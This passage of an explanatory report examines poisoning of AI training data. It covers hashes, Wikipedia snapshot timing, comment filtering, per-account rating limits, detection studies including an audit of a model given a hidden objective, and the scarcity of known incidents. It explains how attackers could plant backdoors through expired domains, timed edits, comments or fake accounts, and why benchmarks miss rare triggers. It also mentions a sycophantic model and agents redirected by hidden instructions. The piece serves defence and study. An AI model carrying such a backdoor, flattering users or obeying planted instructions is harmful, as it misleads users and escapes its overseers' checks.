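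Graf and colleagues suggest also filtering by origin, by flagging pages where strangers can post without an account or giving them less weight. The company would lose some good text, and the filter wouldn't catch poison on a site the company trusts.

Text that agents read needs more detailed records. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the source, author and age of every document an application retrieves, along with a hash of the passage, so that the operator can look for documents that repeatedly appear before safety violations. Their recommendations are for live applications and don't cover attacks on training, but the same log would let a company find every stored session in which an agent had read a malicious page and exclude those sessions from the next training run.

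### Hashes

Checking image hashes fully prevents the attack in which somebody buys expired domains and swaps the images, according to Carlini and colleagues. It also discards a lot of good data. They compared a collection of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would have kept a third of the collection. The other 1.8 million images still online had changed, but resizing or recompressing an image is enough to change its hash.

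A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, so using one would keep more of the data. But attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a real defence.

Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each and found only one per dataset that verified them.

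A closed developer can hash the files it buys, such as batches of labels, when a vendor delivers them. It can then tell later whether an intruder has altered the stored copies, but not whether somebody altered the files before delivery, because a hash shows only whether a file has changed since someone computed the hash.

### Copying times

Changing when and how Wikipedia copies itself would prevent much of the vandalism timed to land in its official copies. Suppose the copying takes time T, visits articles in random order, and moderators need an average time Δ to undo a bad edit. The share of articles protected from a single badly timed edit is then roughly

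```
1 − Δ/T
```

Carlini and colleagues estimate that a malicious edit to English Wikipedia stays up for 2.5 hours before it is reverted, so copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them. This assumes that the attacker doesn't repeat the edit from new accounts.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each copy and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators undo about half of the bad edits they eventually catch within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore leave about a fifth as many of these edits in the copy as waiting five minutes.

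Both measures work less well where there are few moderators, and neither helps against a subtle edit that looks correct to a human reader. Carlini and colleagues estimated that without either measure, an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of articles in the English copy. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They think bans and limits on editing would keep real attackers well below these rates.

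An AI company can't make these changes itself. Carlini and colleagues say Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so a company that respects this rule has to use the official copies.

The rest of the web is harder to protect because no moderators cover every page and there is no trusted earlier version for comparison. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a company could accept a claim or caption only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop someone with a single site, but a network like Pravda might pass the check more easily than an honest specialist with one site.

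### Comments and changed pages

A planted comment is usually a small part of a decent page, so Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of the page before filtering. A company could then remove all comments or judge them by stricter rules, such as accepting only older ones. Removing them would affect few pages, since most have no comment section. Sites where discussion is the main content, such as forums, would lose more, but exempting forums would also let in what attackers post there.

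They also propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. This could reveal a sudden campaign across thousands of old pages. But people add honest comments to old pages all the time, so the company would still need a way to tell which comments to reject.

Website operators could do more to prevent this attack than AI companies. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, 85.2% used WordPress, a program for running websites. They set up their own WordPress sites with default settings that allowed anonymous comments, and all three of their automated methods posted comments successfully. Requiring a login or limiting how fast one visitor can post would make the attack harder, but AI companies can't impose these measures on other people's websites.

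### Accounts and delay

Limiting how much data each account can contribute protects well against one person with one account. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker supplied 200 poisoned ratings. If a company trains on at most five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply that many. Creating 40 accounts is hard if each one needs a verified payment method, but easy if an email address is enough. The company also has to apply the limit before it removes user IDs from the ratings.

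Waiting before training on the data makes the limit more effective. A company often discovers fraudulent accounts days or weeks after they open, and it can drop their ratings if it hasn't trained on them yet. A product like Cursor needs fresh reactions, so it can't wait long and has to rely more on limits and on tests before each release.

### Why ordinary filters and benchmarks miss backdoors

Companies built their quality filters to remove junk, and the filters do that reasonably well. A typical filter scores a page by how closely it resembles text that people consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or educational material. A fluent false statement can get a high score, and Graf and colleagues point out that these filters weren't designed to detect planted text.

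Even removing duplicates didn't help in their experiments. The filter compared entire documents, so it wouldn't match two different articles just because the same comment appeared under both. A filter that compared individual paragraphs would probably catch identical comments, but an attacker could reword each one.

Screening for the format of the planted text is no more reliable. Some of the planted texts about rival brands had "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily find. But at the highest poison share, text without labels shifted the largest model's preferences almost as much before fine-tuning, by 18.2 percentage points compared with 19.0 for labeled text.

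Good benchmark scores are no evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a poisoned model can perform normally on inputs without the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* lists "clean performance", meaning how closely the poisoned model matches a normal one on such inputs, among the standard measures of an attack.

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts. The chance that a test with n questions includes it at least once is

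```
1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n
```

If a trigger phrase appears in about one in a million ordinary questions, a company that tests its model on 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. For a 95% chance, it would need about three million questions, and somebody would still have to notice the strange answer. If the attacker invented the trigger, ordinary questions would almost never contain it.

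Searching the data for odd strings won't find every trigger either. The review distinguishes fixed triggers, such as an inserted word, from triggers based on a broader property of the text, such as its sentence structure or subject. A backdoor triggered by sentence structure needs no unusual words, so there may be nothing obvious to search for.

### Studies of detection

Checks work much better when their designers know what kind of harm to look for. In a 2025 study, Alber, Oermann and colleagues found that ordinary medical tests missed poisoned models. They also built a program that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, and it caught about 92% of harmful content. This approach needs a trustworthy record of the facts, which exists for much of medicine but not for opinions about aircraft makers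 or for every way of writing insecure code. It also screens only the model's answers, so the poison stays in the model.

Access to the training data can make hidden behaviour much easier to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. With so few teams, the exercise can't show how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the parameters. The hidden goal also affected the model's ordinary behaviour, so a backdoor with a rare trigger might have been harder to find.

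A detection rate for one attack is also weak evidence of how well the detector will catch a different one. The method that Severi and colleagues tested on malware classifiers caught every file with a conspicuous watermark but very few with an ordinary-looking one. A company that quotes a detection rate should therefore say which attacks it tested and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

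### Restoring an older version

A company that finds a problem can withdraw the model and restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. This works against poison from any source if the older version is clean. It is most useful for products that learn continuously, because last week's version won't have been trained on a more recent batch of bad ratings.

Reverting to an earlier version of a product is less useful against poison from pretraining, because a company may build several successive products on the same pretrained model, and all of them could contain the same backdoor. The company would have to switch to a different base model or repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of training. Before repeating it, the company would need to identify the poisoned documents, or it might train on them again.

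### Official advice

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, which recommends many of the same controls. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify it with hashes, authenticate later changes with digital signatures, and control who can access the data.

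Most of this protects data after an organisation has collected it. Tracking a web page to its source helps, but a signature on the stored file doesn't show whether a stranger wrote something false on the page. The agencies address that risk separately in their discussion of web data, which draws on the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the updated taxonomy that the US standards agency NIST published in March 2025, likewise recommends verifying downloads against published hashes. It mentions filtering as a way to remove poisoned examples, but warns that finding them in a very large training dataset may be very difficult. A company that follows both documents will be better protected against tampering with its files and downloads, but it can't guarantee that its web data contains no poison.

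### What secrecy adds and removes

Closed developers can apply some controls more effectively than open ones. They can keep their filters secret, crawl at unannounced times and change their rules without telling anyone. They can also plant harmless test examples in their own pipeline to check whether the filters catch them, without showing attackers which ones got through. These controls help only if the company uses them, which outsiders usually can't check.

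Secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching the data for poison that the company missed. Carlini and colleagues did such a search to see whether anyone had already bought expired domains to poison image collections. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images.

In the collection of 3.3 million images, comparing what the images looked like turned up one domain that fitted the pattern. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more domains, but these had not changed owners. Their registrations had lapsed for a while, and the owners had re-encoded the images.

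The researchers also examined LAION-400M, where about three quarters of the 5.6 million domains had at least one modified image. They checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is better evidence than a lack of complaints, because they knew what an attack would look like and looked for it. But they looked for only one kind of attack and checked only a small part of LAION-400M.

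Nobody outside a company can repeat this on a closed dataset. Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers of web datasets keep a public log of the addresses, captions and hashes they distribute, so that anyone can notice unexplained changes. A company with a closed dataset could do something similar by publishing a single hash of the entire dataset. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but an auditor could later use it to confirm that the files the company shows them are the ones it had when it published the hash.

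### The shortage of known attacks

Defenders of closed data can fairly ask why there are so few known cases if poisoning is feasible. Carlini and colleagues raised the same problem in slides presenting their 2023 work, writing that there are "almost no 'real' attacks" despite about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning. They attributed this to researchers often studying how much harm an attack could do and neglecting whether anyone could carry it out. They presented their own attacks on web datasets as practical.

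The incidents that people usually cite involve plausible routes for poisoning, but none is a confirmed case. Nobody has shown publicly that Tay's users changed its parameters, that the Pravda network changed a commercial model through its training data, or that the intruders at Mercor altered any files.

Spam filters are a better example. Elie Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Gmail had faced at least four large-scale attempts to mislead its spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from these false labels. They didn't need to see Google's training data, because any user could report a message. Google noticed these attempts, and they may not have succeeded, but they show that attackers have tried to poison closed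 data.

### Incidents that practitioners reported

Companies may know about attacks that never became public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether they had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). This survey was earlier and smaller than the one about access to training data.

Of the twenty-four people who said yes, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Three of these involved inputs that misled a finished model, and the respondents doubted that two of the three were deliberate.

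The other two (1.4% of the whole sample) were cases of poisoning. One respondent wrote only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Only the sabotage counts as poisoning, if it meant deliberately giving wrong labels. Hiding the dataset from the public would not have stopped these employees.

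Two cases among 139 volunteers can't give a reliable rate for the industry. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for people interested in attacks on AI, who may have been more likely to notice an attack. But only 28.7% of respondents said they knew about security against such attacks, so many might not have recognised poisoning. One respondent described a model that got worse because a single family of malware dominated its training data, which looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

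Fourteen of the respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work said that outsiders couldn't access their data, which was the most common reason. Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them, and five relied on people to check the data. These answers show how common the belief in inaccessible data is, but the researchers didn't test whether it was true in each case.

In their later survey of 271 people, Grosse and colleagues suggested that limited outside access may partly explain why so few incidents are known. This explanation supports the defenders of closed data and is probably right for companies that use only their own records, but it is less convincing for the many companies whose closed datasets include public material.

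### How much silence can prove

A lack of reports is strong evidence only if attacks would usually become public. For that to happen, somebody has to detect the attack, and then somebody has to disclose it. If d is the chance of detection, q is the chance that a detected attack becomes public, and attacks are independent of each other, then n attacks leave no public trace with probability

```
(1 − d × q)^n
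```

Suppose companies detect 10% of attacks and disclose 20% of those they detect. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of ten attacks becomes public is about 82%. The table compares this with a more optimistic case in which companies detect half of all attacks and disclose half of those. The detection and disclosure rates in both cases are invented.

| Number of attacks | Chance of no public trace (10% detected, 20% of those disclosed) | Chance of no public trace (50% detected, 50% of those disclosed) |
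|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 6% |
| 50 | 36% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | 13% | Under 0.1% |

Someone who initially thinks that no attacks and ten attacks are equally likely should consider ten attacks less likely after hearing of none. In the pessimistic case, the probability of ten attacks falls only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. In the optimistic case, it falls to about 5%. The lack of reported cases can therefore be strong evidence against attacks or nearly worthless, depending on how good companies are at detecting poisoning and how willing they are to admit it.

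Nobody seems to know which case is closer to the truth. In the survey of 271 people, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50 in a way that suggested guessing, and the researchers discarded them.

Attacks probably aren't independent either. If the same method gets past every company's checks, the attacks that use it will tend to stay hidden together, which makes a lack of reported cases more likely than the formula implies. Conversely, once somebody publishes a way to find a particular kind of poison, companies may discover many old cases at once.

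### Cheaper ways to attack

There may be few cases because attackers have little reason to poison training data. A person who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim can publish a page for its search tool to find, and see within days whether it worked. Poisoning the pretraining data could take months, and the attacker might never learn whether the text got into the dataset. Attackers can also steal a password to get a company's secrets, or make an agent misbehave by hiding instructions on a page it will read.

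The 2022 survey gives some support to this explanation. Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for their most pressing security problems. Respondents mentioned ordinary security problems, such as controlling who can log in, 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. One respondent said that traditional attacks generally work on AI systems too and still seem to be the most common.

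If this explanation is right, most companies face little immediate danger from poisoning, but closed data isn't the reason. Attackers may turn to poisoning if companies get better at blocking hidden instructions and false search results. Unlike these easier methods, a backdoor keeps working after the planted page is gone and can affect everyone who uses the model. A government or a well-funded criminal group might consider that worth a long wait.

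Poisoning is more practical against products that learn from their users every few hours, because an attacker can see the results quickly, change tactics and try again, as spammers could with Gmail. The lack of known attacks on models that companies retrain once or twice a year is therefore weak evidence that these frequently updated products are safe.
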